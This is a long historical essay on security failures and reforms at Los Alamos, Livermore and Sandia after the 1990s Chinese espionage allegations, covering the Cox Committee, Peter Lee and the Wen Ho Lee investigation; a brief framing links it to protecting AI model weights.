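# Security reform at US nuclear weapons laboratories after the 1990s espionage controversies, and what it teaches AI developers

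## How did the weapons laboratories guard secrets before 1995?

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. In the late 1990s, allegations that China had obtained US warhead secrets led to about ten years of security reform at all three. The government rebuilt their defenses against foreign spies, created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to oversee them, and moved classified work onto computers from which users cannot copy data. Many scientists resisted, and lapses continued for years. This history is also relevant to companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because anyone who copies their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run the model.

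Before the scandal, the weapons laboratories already had armed guards, background checks and fifty years of secrecy rules. These protections were not enough, partly because of who was in charge.

### Who owned the laboratories and who ran them

Los Alamos developed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, as part of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia does the engineering for most of the other parts of each weapon. In 1998 contractors employed about 20,800 people at the three laboratories.

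The government owns each laboratory's site, buildings and equipment, and a university or company supplies the employees and managers. Sandia's *Historical perspective* traces this division to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy (DOE) has been the owner since 1977. The University of California operated Los Alamos and Livermore from their founding. AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 until 1993, when, according to the National Academies, Martin Marietta (later Lockheed Martin) took over. The model is still used at Los Alamos, where the National Nuclear Security Administration (2018) gave the contract to Triad National Security.

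Wartime officials chose contractor operation to recruit top scientists quickly, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, and Congress kept it after the war. Even in the harshest official review of laboratory security, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a four-member panel under former senator Warren Rudman wanted to keep the model. The panel thought DOE incapable of reforming itself, but it credited contractor operation with attracting scientists of the highest caliber.

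The government had weak control over its weapons contractors. According to *Department of Energy Contract Management* (1992), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program after the war, feared losing its contractors and adopted a "philosophy of least interference." Secrecy also kept outside auditors away. The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited these contracts and kept reimbursing nearly all of the contractors' costs, in some cases including money and materials that their employees had stolen. At the DOE field office in Albuquerque, four people monitored the finances of seven contractors that received about $4.1 billion in fiscal year 1991.

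Under this arrangement, DOE wrote the security rules and paid for the guards, while the contractor hired, trained and disciplined the people who had to follow the rules. A DOE field office graded the contractor's work. At Los Alamos, most of the money came from a headquarters office outside the field office's chain of command. Sandia at one point answered to nine separate DOE security organizations.

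DOE's performance evaluations gave the University of California, the contractor for Los Alamos and Livermore, little reason to care about security. GAO's Victor Rezendes (1999), in *Key Factors Underlying Security Problems at DOE Facilities*, told a House subcommittee that security counted for about 5 percent of the university's evaluation. The Los Alamos contract had 102 performance measures and the Livermore contract had 86, but none concerned counterintelligence. DOE's security report rated Los Alamos "marginal" for 1997 and 1998, yet its evaluation of the contractor rated the laboratory "excellent" in security. In the year of that evaluation, the laboratory had 45 compromises and infractions involving classified matter, compared with a previous average of 20. The university had also never had to compete for either contract.

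Laboratory managers would not have described their laboratories as neglected. In 1998 GAO reported that several advisory groups had accused DOE of micromanaging the laboratories. A laboratory can be both micromanaged and neglected, because nine overseers create a great deal of paperwork even if none of them has the power to penalize a lapse.

### Clearances, need to know and separate networks

To see a nuclear weapons secret, a person needed both a Q clearance and a need to know. DOE grants a Q clearance after a background investigation, and it makes someone eligible for access to weapons design information. Need to know means that the person's job requires that particular secret. DOE grants a clearance once and reviews it every few years, but need to know depends on colleagues and computer systems applying it every day to each document or file.

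Security in the narrow sense protects places, people and information with fences, safes, clearances and passwords. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping foreign spying by learning what foreign services want, briefing scientists before they travel, and noticing when someone behaves oddly. A laboratory can be good at security and bad at counterintelligence. Fences could not keep out Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at wartime Los Alamos, because he worked there.

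The laboratories did open research alongside weapons work, so they also ran separate computer networks, with classified ones for secrets and unclassified ones for ordinary research and email. This separation works only if the networks are not connected and users cannot move files between them. A hacker on the internet cannot reach data on a properly isolated network, but may be able to once an employee moves it to an unclassified one.

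### Strong fences, weak control of people and data

DOE first spent its money on keeping intruders out. After a January 1983 report on the laboratories' vulnerability to terrorism, it began a five-year program that roughly doubled the safeguards and security budget and paid for guards, helicopters, fortified towers, vehicle barriers and alarms. The Rudman panel was impressed by the result and found only a few instances in the laboratories' history where an outsider could have broken in by force. By 1996 Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed officer, counting those off duty. The guards' skills were less impressive, at least in 1990, when GAO reported that 42 of the 54 guards at Los Alamos had failed a test of tasks such as shooting and arresting an intruder.

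DOE spending on safeguards and security fell by roughly a third during the decade before the panel reported, and cuts in the early and mid-1990s reduced the number of officers by 40 to 50 percent. But the cuts alone probably do not explain the weak protection of data, which had never received much of the money. If spending doubled in the 1980s and then fell by a third, it would still have ended about a third above its starting point, before adjusting for inflation.

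Rezendes testified that DOE gave its facilities no direct funding for counterintelligence before fiscal year 1997. Eight high-risk facilities used overhead accounts to fund it, with a combined $1.4 million and 15 staff. Los Alamos paid for 1.1 staff-years in 1996, so roughly one person had to keep track of thousands of foreign visitors and more than 1,000 trips abroad by the laboratory's scientists.

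Clearances were too easy to get. A report to the Energy Secretary covering 1992 noted that DOE granted the clearances its three weapons laboratories requested, and that the laboratories' policy was to clear every employee, whether or not the job involved secrets. Some people held clearances for convenience, such as to shorten the morning walk from the car to the office. One investigation found that its subject had received a Q clearance simply to avoid the delay of processing a visit. Once someone had an unnecessary clearance, only the need-to-know rule stood between them and the secrets.

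The practice of giving people Q clearances they did not need is less uncertain than its exact scale. The body of the Rudman report describes more than 2,000 unneeded clearances at a single laboratory. The chronology that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board attached to the report lists audits with smaller numbers at more places: 928 people in Nevada, 1,058 at laboratories and plants under the Albuquerque office, and requests for more than 500 at Los Alamos. These figures add up to a similar total, but they suggest a habit across the whole weapons complex rather than at one site.

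Control of paper records was also loose. In a 1990 inventory, Livermore could not find 12,000 of its roughly 600,000 secret documents, and a search turned up only about 2,000 of them. Officials at DOE and the laboratory blamed bad record keeping, not theft. They may well have been right, but nobody could know, because DOE did not plan to assess the possible damage until more than a year after GAO reported the loss.

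In 1986 DOE inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could "deliberately declassify a classified file without detection" and move it from the computer system's secure partition to the open one. They said any authorized user, on or off the site, could have this ability. The Rudman panel did not name the laboratory, but its chronology lists an inspection of Los Alamos in November of that year. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that classified weapons codes had gone from Los Alamos's classified system to an unclassified computer.

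Inspectors found in 1988, 1992 and 1994 that Los Alamos had not adequately separated its classified and unclassified networks. The laboratory partly fixed the problem in 1997, but classified information turned up on the unclassified network again in 1998. Elsewhere in the weapons complex, people sent classified information to outsiders by ordinary email.

DOE's auditors recorded how long such faults lasted. The panel published some of the figures:

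| Fault or task | Months |
| --- | --- |
| 2,750 of 3,000 unclassified terminals connected to a classified network | 31 |
| Writing and approving a network security plan | 31 |
| Writing a work order to replace a lock at a facility with sensitive nuclear information | 35 |
| Fixing a doorknob that stuck open and gave access to sensitive areas | 45 |
| Correcting the unsafe storage of cryptographic materials for secure telephones | 51 |

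These cases show that a known security weakness could remain for years without anyone being forced to fix it. The panel chose them because they were remarkable, and it gave no average repair time, so we cannot tell from them how long a typical repair took.

None of this proves that spies exploited these weaknesses. The panel had 90 days and relied heavily on earlier audits, which were meant to find faults. It concluded that foreign services had certainly obtained some sensitive weapons information, but that the hard evidence pointed to only sporadic penetrations of the laboratories. Weak controls made it harder to tell how much had been stolen, since a theft could easily have left no trace.

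### The reforms that failed, 1976 to 1996

Officials knew about most of these weaknesses and tried several times to fix them. The earliest attempts concerned who should own the laboratories. In 1976 a federal study considered moving them to the Defense Department, making them a freestanding agency, or leaving them in the Energy Research and Development Administration. Congress left them there. A year later the new DOE absorbed that administration, along with parts of more than 40 other agencies, and weapons security became one concern of a department created to deal with an energy crisis.

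Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner revived the idea of moving the laboratories to the Defense Department in the 1980s. The Reagan administration headed them off by agreeing to a blue-ribbon panel. The panel studied the question for six months and reported in July 1985, and the laboratories stayed in DOE.

Narrower reforms made more progress but were later reversed. After GAO criticized the screening of foreign visitors in 1988, DOE required more background checks and borrowed an FBI agent to help build a counterintelligence program. The agent could not get access to managers above his division and left within a year. The FBI recalled two more agents in 1994, citing DOE headquarters' lack of control over the program. That same year, DOE exempted Los Alamos and Sandia from many of the background checks to save money and reduce a backlog.

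James Watkins, who became Energy Secretary in 1989, made a broader attempt. His task force reported in December 1990 that the direction, coordination, conduct and oversight of security were unacceptable. It also found that DOE had split responsibility for classified and unclassified computer security between two organizations, which diluted the expertise of both. Watkins left in January 1993 with the change of administration, and his successor, Hazel O'Leary, made openness a priority. Officials told the Rudman panel that she ended some of Watkins's security programs, and the panel wrote that the task force's initiatives "all but evaporated."

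The same task force concluded that security would suffer little if DOE stopped checking records on foreign visitors, so the 1994 exemptions had some support from the reformers' own work.

Charles Curtis, the Deputy Secretary, made the last attempt. On November 21, 1996, after finding signs of serious trouble, he met the laboratory directors and the heads of DOE's field offices and told them to begin new measures on foreign visitors and counterintelligence. His plan had six initiatives and called for each laboratory to assess the threats it faced. Curtis left in 1997. Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999), which dates his directive to 1997, reported that DOE never fully carried it out and apparently dropped it when he left. Elizabeth Moler, acting Secretary in 1998, testified under oath that nobody had ever told her the plan existed.

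The Rudman panel believed that officials at DOE and the laboratories defeated reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave. DOE had nine Secretaries in 22 years, who stayed about 30 months on average. Every item in the table above took longer than that. Deputy Secretaries averaged less than two years, while the University of California had run Los Alamos for more than half a century.

I think this explanation fits the last two attempts much better than the first two. In 1976 and 1985, elected leaders considered the alternatives and kept the existing structure, so there was no reform to outlast. Watkins's and Curtis's measures did lapse when their sponsors left, but that could have happened without a deliberate plan. Curtis's initiatives were instructions from one official and were not in a statute. As late as April 1999, the contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore still contained no measure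 for counterintelligence. A contractor therefore risked very little by ignoring his initiatives after he left.

Pressure from Congress did not fix DOE's weak counterintelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee addressed the subject in eight annual authorization acts between 1990 and 1999. Edward Curran, the FBI official who took over the program in 1998, told Government Executive that he was the fourth agent the bureau had sent, and that the structure around his predecessors had kept them from doing their jobs. In November 1998 he told a House committee investigating Chinese espionage that DOE had not had a counterintelligence program "for many, many years."

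## What did the Cox Committee find, and how well has it held up?

In June 1998, the House created the committee that later heard Curran, with Christopher Cox as chairman, to find out whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, not to study the weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), the committee turned to nuclear secrets on October 15, when Donald Rumsfeld, who had led a commission on missile threats, indicated a problem in that area. It then took two days of testimony on the subject from DOE, the CIA and the FBI. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on December 30, and the committee released a declassified version on May 25, 1999.

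The chapter on nuclear weapons, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, including every warhead then deployed on US intercontinental missiles. The most advanced was the W-88, a small, powerful warhead for missiles launched from Trident submarines. The committee also wrote that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories for decades, and that this "almost certainly continues today." It quoted Curran's verdict that DOE's counterintelligence program did not meet even minimal standards, and expected no real improvement before 2000. The report's overview went further, claiming that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own."

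In the public debate that followed, people often failed to distinguish whether China had obtained secrets, whether those secrets came from the laboratories, and how much they helped China. The evidence is much better on some of these questions than on others.

### Did China obtain secrets?

Suspicion began with China's nuclear tests of 1992 to 1996. China's older warheads were huge, roughly equivalent to US designs of the 1950s. US analysts inferred from the yields of the new tests, and from what they knew of Chinese missile programs, that China was now developing small, light warheads. Some suspected that it had stolen the designs, but the tests could not show where China had learned to build them.

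In 1995 a "walk-in," someone who volunteers information without being recruited, gave the CIA a Chinese document classified "Secret" at a location outside China. According to the Cox Committee, the document contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other US warheads, and it "definitely confirmed" the earlier suspicions. The Rudman panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which also reviewed the document, counted seven warheads in all.

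The CIA later determined that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has explained publicly why a spy service would reveal its success. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006) lists several theories. China may have wanted to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, to set off a disruptive spy hunt, or to cast suspicion on Chinese students in the United States so that they would return to China. China may also have made a mistake, or one of its rivals may have planted the papers.

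The document is still useful evidence, because the CIA and other analysts who reviewed it concluded that it contained US warhead design information, and whoever wrote it must have had that information. But if Chinese intelligence chose what the CIA would see, it may also have influenced where American investigators looked.

"Information on seven warheads" covers losses that differed greatly in seriousness. Representative John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee who had voted for its report, set out what he called the intelligence community's best estimate in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*.

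| Warhead | Missile | What China obtained, according to Spratt | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W-70 | Lance | Design information | Late 1970s |
| W-88 | Trident D-5 | Design information on the warhead and its reentry vehicle | 1984–1988 |
| W-62, W-76, W-78, W-87 | Minuteman III, Trident C-4, Peacekeeper | Classified facts on reentry vehicles and weight-to-yield ratios, but no design information | 1984–1988 |
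| W-56 | Minuteman II | Not on his list | |

A reentry vehicle is the hardened shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. A rival can learn from a weight-to-yield ratio how much explosive power the Americans got from a given weight. That gives the rival a useful target, but not the means of reaching it. That leaves two warheads whose design information is known to have been lost. One, the W-70, was a short-range "neutron bomb," designed to kill more by radiation than by blast. Spratt did not think it belonged among the country's most advanced weapons.

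The best documented disclosure in the committee's report concerned laser fusion, not any of these warheads. Peter Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen, worked at Los Alamos from 1984 to 1991. On a visit to China in January 1985, he told Chinese weapons scientists how to create tiny fusion explosions with lasers, answering questions and drawing diagrams. The fuel sits in a capsule inside a small chamber called a hohlraum, and the laser's heat compresses it until it fuses. Weapons designers use the technique to study nuclear explosions in miniature, which is especially valuable to a country that has given up full-scale tests.

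In May 1997, Peter Lee, who by then worked for the Livermore contractor TRW, lectured in Beijing on detecting submarines by radar. He showed an image of a ship's wake, drew a graph, and told his audience where to filter the data to make the wake easier to find. About two hours after the talk, he erased the graph and tore up the image.

The FBI investigated Lee for years without finding incriminating evidence until he confessed in a series of hostile interviews in 1997. That December he pleaded guilty to passing classified defense information in 1985 and to falsifying reports of his contacts with Chinese citizens. He received a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service. The Defense Department had asked prosecutors not to use the submarine research, which it considered too sensitive for a trial. The Congressional Research Service notes that Energy Secretary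 Hazel O'Leary had already declassified the laser work in 1993. Lee's lawyer said Lee was not a spy and had made mistakes while trying to help Chinese scientists and raise his own reputation. The committee suspected that he had passed on more than he admitted.

Lee gave away these secrets mostly by talking and drawing. Better locks or separate computer networks would not have stopped him.

On April 21, 1999, a month before the public saw the Cox report, CIA Director George Tenet released the main findings of the government's own assessment of the wider losses, which the committee had requested. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer for nuclear programs, led a team from across the government that included weapons designers from all three laboratories. The team concluded that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons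 information by espionage. The Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* reports that China had "at least basic design information" on several modern reentry vehicles, including the one for the W-88, and had also learned about features of the neutron bomb. Walpole's team could not determine the full extent of the losses and did not know whether China had any blueprints.

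A panel led by retired Admiral David Jeremiah then reviewed the assessment. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel's six members agreed with the findings. One member was John Foster, a veteran of the nuclear laboratories. Spratt complained that the Cox Committee never had time to hear from him, so on this point the assessment had expertise that the committee lacked.

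China denied all the allegations, saying in July 1999 that a country that already had atomic and hydrogen bombs would naturally master the neutron bomb by its own efforts. But Walpole's team, Jeremiah's panel and the Rudman panel all studied the classified evidence and accepted that China had obtained secrets. The Cox Committee was right about this, though its wording made the losses sound more uniform than they were.

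### Did the secrets come from the weapons laboratories?

Lee's 1985 disclosure came from a weapons laboratory, because he was working at Los Alamos at the time. The W-70 information probably did too. The FBI identified a suspect at Livermore, who lost their job after a two-year investigation, but the government never had enough evidence to bring charges.

The W-88 case was the weakest of the three, although it caused most of the scandal. The Rudman panel noted that key technical information about the warhead had been available to numerous government and military bodies since at least 1983, and that private contractors had such information too. The leak could therefore have come from many places besides the laboratories. Yet the government opened only one investigation, which covered one warhead out of seven, considered only bomb designers at the laboratories as possible sources, and looked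 at only four years. DOE investigators compared a list of people who had worked on the W-88 with a list of people who had traveled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. This led them to Wen Ho Lee, a suspect at Los Alamos whose case was unrelated to Peter Lee's. The government never charged him with espionage.

The FBI widened its inquiry in April 1999. By October 2000, investigators had shifted their attention to the Pentagon and its contractors, according to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service. Intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies obtained more secrets about missiles, including heat shields, than about nuclear warheads. If the W-88 data leaked from a missile contractor, reforms at Los Alamos would not have prevented it.

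The Cox Committee claimed that China "almost certainly" still had access to the laboratories in 1999. It reasoned that China had stolen significant secrets as recently as the mid-1990s and that the laboratories' defenses were still poor. One of its main examples of recent theft was a 1996 intelligence report that China had acquired more information about the neutron bomb. Spratt wrote that this example depended on a single piece of intelligence of undetermined reliability. The government reportedly had no evidence that any weapons laboratory was involved. The committee also referred to another recent theft but could not describe it because the Clinton administration considered the details too sensitive to publish.

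Walpole's team used the words "almost certainly" for the narrower claim that China was making aggressive efforts to collect information. This is easier to believe, but a country can try hard to recruit spies without having any in place. The published findings, which Tenet called completely consistent with the classified ones, do not include a claim that China still had sources inside the laboratories. The committee may have been right, but the public evidence doesn't justify its confidence.

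### How much did the secrets help China?

The committee's best argument was that China had carried out too few nuclear tests to have developed advanced warheads by itself. China had conducted 45 by 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. The committee believed the stolen information had saved China years of work by showing its designers what worked and helping them avoid dead ends.

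This argument has some force, but the number of tests is a crude measure. A country that develops small warheads after others have already knows they are possible, and it can learn from decades of published science. China had also developed weapons quickly before. The physicist Richard Garwin noted in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* that China tested its first two-stage thermonuclear weapon little more than two years after its first atomic bomb.

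The committee also expressed doubts, which received less attention than its accusations. It acknowledged that the effect of the losses was hard to measure "because so much is unknown." It thought China might not build exact copies of US warheads, and it did not think the thefts immediately changed the strategic balance.

Walpole's team agreed that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's program and helped China concentrate on promising designs. But they thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own work than to copy American warheads. They could not determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from publications, conferences, declassified documents, press leaks and its own research. As of April 1999, they saw no resulting modernization of China's deployed missiles. The Rudman panel considered the team's assessment the most accurate available. It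 rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W-88.

The report's phrase "on a par with our own" has held up worst. Spratt objected to it when a witness said it, when the committee edited its report, and later in print. He doubted that China had anything like a full set of blueprints for the W-88, which has thousands of parts. Still, he wrote that China had tested a "W-88 derivative," and he stood by the committee's finding that security had failed. Norm Dicks, the committee's senior Democrat, called the report a worst-case scenario.

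Garwin doubted that China would want a W-88. The W-88's reentry vehicle is a narrow cone, less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base. The shape keeps the warhead accurate in high winds, which matters for hitting an underground missile silo. It also forces designers either to carry heavy ballast in the nose or to spend more to make the warhead thin enough to fit far forward in the cone. China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and it intended them for retaliation against cities, so it had little use for the extra accuracy.

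In December 1999 four scholars published a longer critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), through Stanford University. In it, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that if the W-88 allegations were true, the main benefit to China would be a smaller warhead for road-mobile missiles. These missiles would be harder to destroy in a first strike, which he thought would make a crisis more stable. He also argued that China could not field a new warhead without testing it, and that it had promised to stop testing.

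The critics had a stake in the dispute. The Stanford volume's editor, Michael May, had been director of Livermore, and one of the volume's authors worked there. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all of the committee's important findings were based on classified information. That is a reasonable answer to outsiders, but a much weaker one to Walpole's team and Jeremiah's panel, who had access to secret evidence and still reached more cautious conclusions.

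### What later research changed

Later research suggests that the critics underestimated China's warheads. Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) reconstructs the purpose of each Chinese test up to 1996. It draws on personal accounts and publications by Chinese weapons scientists and engineers, according to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026).

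*Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Mark Schneider, 2026) summarizes Zhang's technical findings. In 1992 China tested the "535," a 210-kilogram warhead with a yield of 425 kilotons. Zhang considers it similar to the W-88 and about 80 percent as efficient. China developed it for the DF-31, the road-mobile missile that worried the Cox Committee. By 1996 it had also developed a 95-kilogram warhead with a yield of 95 kilotons, about 90 percent as efficient as the American W-76.

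If Zhang is right, the committee had a better idea than its critics of what China could build. Panofsky thought it extremely unlikely that the DF-31 would carry a new, untested warhead, but by Zhang's account China had tested the warhead seven years earlier. The argument that stolen designs were of little use without testing is also much weaker, because China had done the tests before it stopped testing.

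Zhang's findings do not show that China stole the design, and he largely denies that espionage brought significant benefits. Schneider, a former Pentagon official at a think tank that has argued for renewed US testing, thinks, based on the same numbers, that the "535" could be a Chinese version of the W-88, at least in its second stage. But two teams working on the same problem may arrive at similar weights and yields, so the resemblance does not show whether China copied the design. The memoirs are also inconclusive, since Chinese weapons scientists have little reason to credit foreign designs for their work. The dates don't resolve the question either, because China began its campaign for a second generation of warheads in the late 1970s, and by then, according to US intelligence, it had also begun its large effort to collect American nuclear secrets.

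Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who repeatedly visited China's weapons establishment, had better access to it than almost any other American. In 2001 the press reported on a book manuscript in which he argued that China had made important advances without espionage. Chinese scientists had told him that they began work on small warheads in the 1970s, but that a lack of supercomputers delayed them until a successful test in September 1992. Yet Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* says Stillman credited espionage as well as Chinese talent, determination, and knowledge gathered "one graduate student at a time."

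The committee's forecasts of warhead numbers were too high. It judged that China could have more than 1,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by 2015 if it aggressively developed missiles with multiple warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* that China had about 600 warheads of all kinds, although they believed its arsenal was growing faster than any other country's.

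Garwin, Panofsky and Spratt all saw the treaty banning nuclear tests as a major obstacle to China's use of stolen designs. That view also looks less secure now. In February 2026, Cohen and Atwood reported in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push* that US intelligence agencies believe China has carried out at least one secret explosive test in recent years.

### What could a reform rest on?

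The committee's least dramatic claim, that counterintelligence was below minimal standards, has held up best. Panofsky complained that the committee never defined these standards, and pointed out that the laboratories had effective guards, clearance checks and automated gates. He was right that the standards were undefined, but the committee gave specific examples of weak security. Besides the poorly separated networks, it noted that more than 250,000 unmonitored emails left Sandia every week. Scientists from a national laboratory also once met foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to get around their laboratory's security procedures.

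Even people who thought the thefts did little harm agreed that security at the laboratories was weak. Garwin called counterintelligence "clearly inadequate" and criticized DOE for neglecting basic measures, such as logging who used its classified computers and what they did on them. Panofsky accepted that there had been lapses and that the laboratories needed to improve.

The Rudman panel thought this was enough to justify reform, even without proof that a spy had taken the W-88 from Los Alamos. It argued that leaders should act on the probability of danger and not wait for certainty. The panel knew of one laboratory where officials had at first refused to fix a vulnerability because nobody had assigned a probability to a loss. Nobody could have estimated that probability without good records of who had opened or copied a file. Requiring proof of theft before reform would therefore delay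 change longest at the laboratories with the worst records.

Some security measures are worth having no matter who leaked the W-88 information. Access logs and properly separated networks would make any theft harder and easier to trace, without requiring officials to guess which country was responsible. The committee's evidence also directly supports training scientists before they travel. Besides Peter Lee, the committee described an American who offered an analogy when Chinese colleagues pressed him to solve a weapons problem, and realized at once that he had said too much.

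Broad restrictions on foreign scientists needed separate evidence that visitors had been taking secrets. Garwin noted that the committee did not claim this, and that the people in its cases were US citizens. Panofsky feared in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that such restrictions would make it harder for the laboratories to recruit good scientists and could do more damage than the spying. In the spring of 1999, however, much of the public pressure for reform came from the W-88 case and its one suspect at Los Alamos.

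## What did the Wen Ho Lee case show about insiders and investigations?

That suspect, Wen Ho Lee, was a Taiwan-born US citizen who had worked at Los Alamos since 1978. He worked on computer codes in X Division, the group that designs thermonuclear weapons. The FBI investigated him three times between 1982 and 1999. During that time, he copied a library of weapons codes onto portable tapes, and nobody acted on the signs of copying until after he lost his job.

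Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two official inquiries. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, led the Department of Justice's internal review, which he finished in May 2000. Senator Arlen Specter's Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight published its *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* in 2001. Bellows and the senators agree on most of the facts but not on who deserves the most blame.

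### Three investigations of one man

The first investigation of Lee began with a wiretapped call in December 1982. Lee told a former Livermore scientist, whom the Congressional Research Service identifies as the suspect in the neutron bomb case, that he thought he could find out who had "squealed." When FBI agents asked about the call, Lee denied making it, but he admitted sending papers to Taiwan's representatives without clearing them with DOE. The papers were unclassified but stamped as not for foreign distribution. DOE's security office recommended removing his access to secrets. Instead, the FBI used him to help investigate the Livermore scientist, and it closed its investigation of Lee in March 1984 after a polygraph test that it considered satisfactory.

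Ten years later, a leading Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and made clear that he knew Lee well. Lee had never reported meeting him, though DOE rules required him to. A source also told the FBI that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. The FBI opened a second inquiry in April 1994, but nobody examined Lee's computer. In November 1995 the FBI set the inquiry aside because DOE was looking for the source of the W-88 leak and Lee's name had come up in that search.

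DOE's search went wrong at the start. In 1995 its panel of weapons scientists judged that China had obtained a limited amount of classified US design data, but DOE officials gave the FBI a different account. Bellows's review for the Department of Justice concluded that the FBI spent "years investigating the wrong crime" as a result. Censors removed the exact wording of the officials' account from the published review.

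According to the senators, DOE's investigators went wrong by assuming that stolen secrets had caused the rapid improvement in China's warheads. If so, someone had probably handed over the whole W-88 design, and it made sense to look for one person in one place. Without that assumption, it was also possible that the facts in the walk-in document had leaked in pieces, from several people over several years.

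In May 1996 DOE gave the FBI a report that called Lee and his wife, Sylvia, the "most logical suspects." The report also named other people, and DOE urged the FBI to take over because DOE had done all that the law allowed it to do. The FBI opened a third investigation two days later and concentrated almost entirely on the Lees. Agents in Albuquerque later learned that about 250 people a year had had access to the W-88 information. Some of the couple's contacts were also less suspicious than they looked, because Sylvia Lee gave the FBI information about Chinese visitors between 1985 and 1991.

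Bellows thought DOE's misleading report had encouraged this narrow focus, though he also faulted the FBI for not checking it. The senators put more of the blame on the FBI, and their argument is stronger for the years after 1996. In the summer of 1996, the CIA warned that a hostile intelligence service might control the person who had supplied the walk-in document. The FBI stopped work for nearly three weeks, then resumed without reconsidering its theory.

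The FBI did not even pursue this theory vigorously. For much of the investigation, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program, which was the office's fourth-lowest priority. According to the Department of Justice review, no more than one agent was actively working on the case until 1999, and at one point none was. Headquarters sent two more agents, but Albuquerque gave them other work. In December 1997, headquarters ordered 15 investigative steps. Albuquerque took almost 11 months to reply and seriously pursued only two of the steps.

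### What Lee copied

In 1993 and 1994 Lee gathered secret and confidential weapons files into 19 collections on the classified computer system. He moved them to the unclassified system, then copied 17 of the collections onto nine portable tapes. In 1997, when he was the main suspect in an espionage case, he made a tenth tape directly from the classified system, using a tape drive that Los Alamos had installed on his classified computer. Altogether he copied more than 800 megabytes, equivalent to over 400,000 pages.

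The tapes held source codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, along with data on how materials behave at very high pressures and temperatures. They also held "input decks," which describe the shapes and materials of actual nuclear devices. Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, testified that Lee had placed the supporting files behind each code that needed them. Someone who obtained the tapes would therefore have needed few extra instructions to run the codes.

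Weapons scientists disagreed about how much harm the tapes could do. Stephen Younger, who ran the weapons program at Los Alamos, told a court that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance." Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, disputed the government's description. John Richter, another weapons scientist, testified that 99 percent of the information was unclassified, but later told the senators that this figure applied only to the codes. He thought the loss would be "marginally harmful, at worst," but acknowledged that the input decks were important.

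The government also had to concede that the material was classified Secret, not Top Secret, which meant laboratories could send it to each other by registered mail. When Lee copied the files, they were in a special category for bulk computer output that was hard to sort into classified and unclassified. The senators still found the government's experts more convincing.

Nobody established why Lee made the tapes. Prosecutors inferred from his secrecy that he wanted to injure the United States, but the judge noted that they had no direct evidence of this. In his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, Lee described the files as old, flawed codes that he had downloaded as part of his job. Seven of the tapes were missing, and Lee said he had destroyed them.

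The government never showed that China or anyone else received the files, but if nobody took them, that was largely luck. Lee had left copies on a network linked to the internet, and some stayed there for about five years. Between October 1997 and June 1998 alone, foreign hackers reportedly made more than 300 attacks on DOE's unclassified systems.

### Why nobody stopped him

Los Alamos already had software that compared each scientist's computer use with that person's normal pattern, and it flagged Lee's transfers in 1993. It also flagged about 180 other users in an average week. DOE later explained that many scientists were moving data at the time because of changes to the computers. Nobody told counterintelligence staff about Lee. The software flagged him again in 1997, but the FBI did not learn of either alert until April 1999. Investigating 180 people a week would have been difficult,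 but the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight pointed out that someone could have checked whether any of them was already under investigation.

The FBI also missed several chances to search Lee's computer. In April 1995 he signed a form consenting to monitoring, but when the FBI asked for access in November 1996, the laboratory's counterintelligence staff did not find the form. FBI lawyers therefore decided that the bureau needed an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a special court authorize surveillance of suspected foreign agents. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused to send the FBI's application to the court, partly because they saw little evidence that Lee was currently spying.

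Bellows thought the lawyers were wrong, because the application showed probable cause on its face. But he also found it repeated DOE's misstatements, so nobody who knew the truth could have submitted it to a court. According to the Department of Justice review, the FBI could have searched Lee's computer files without resolving this dispute at any time from 1996 to 1998, and possibly as early as 1994.

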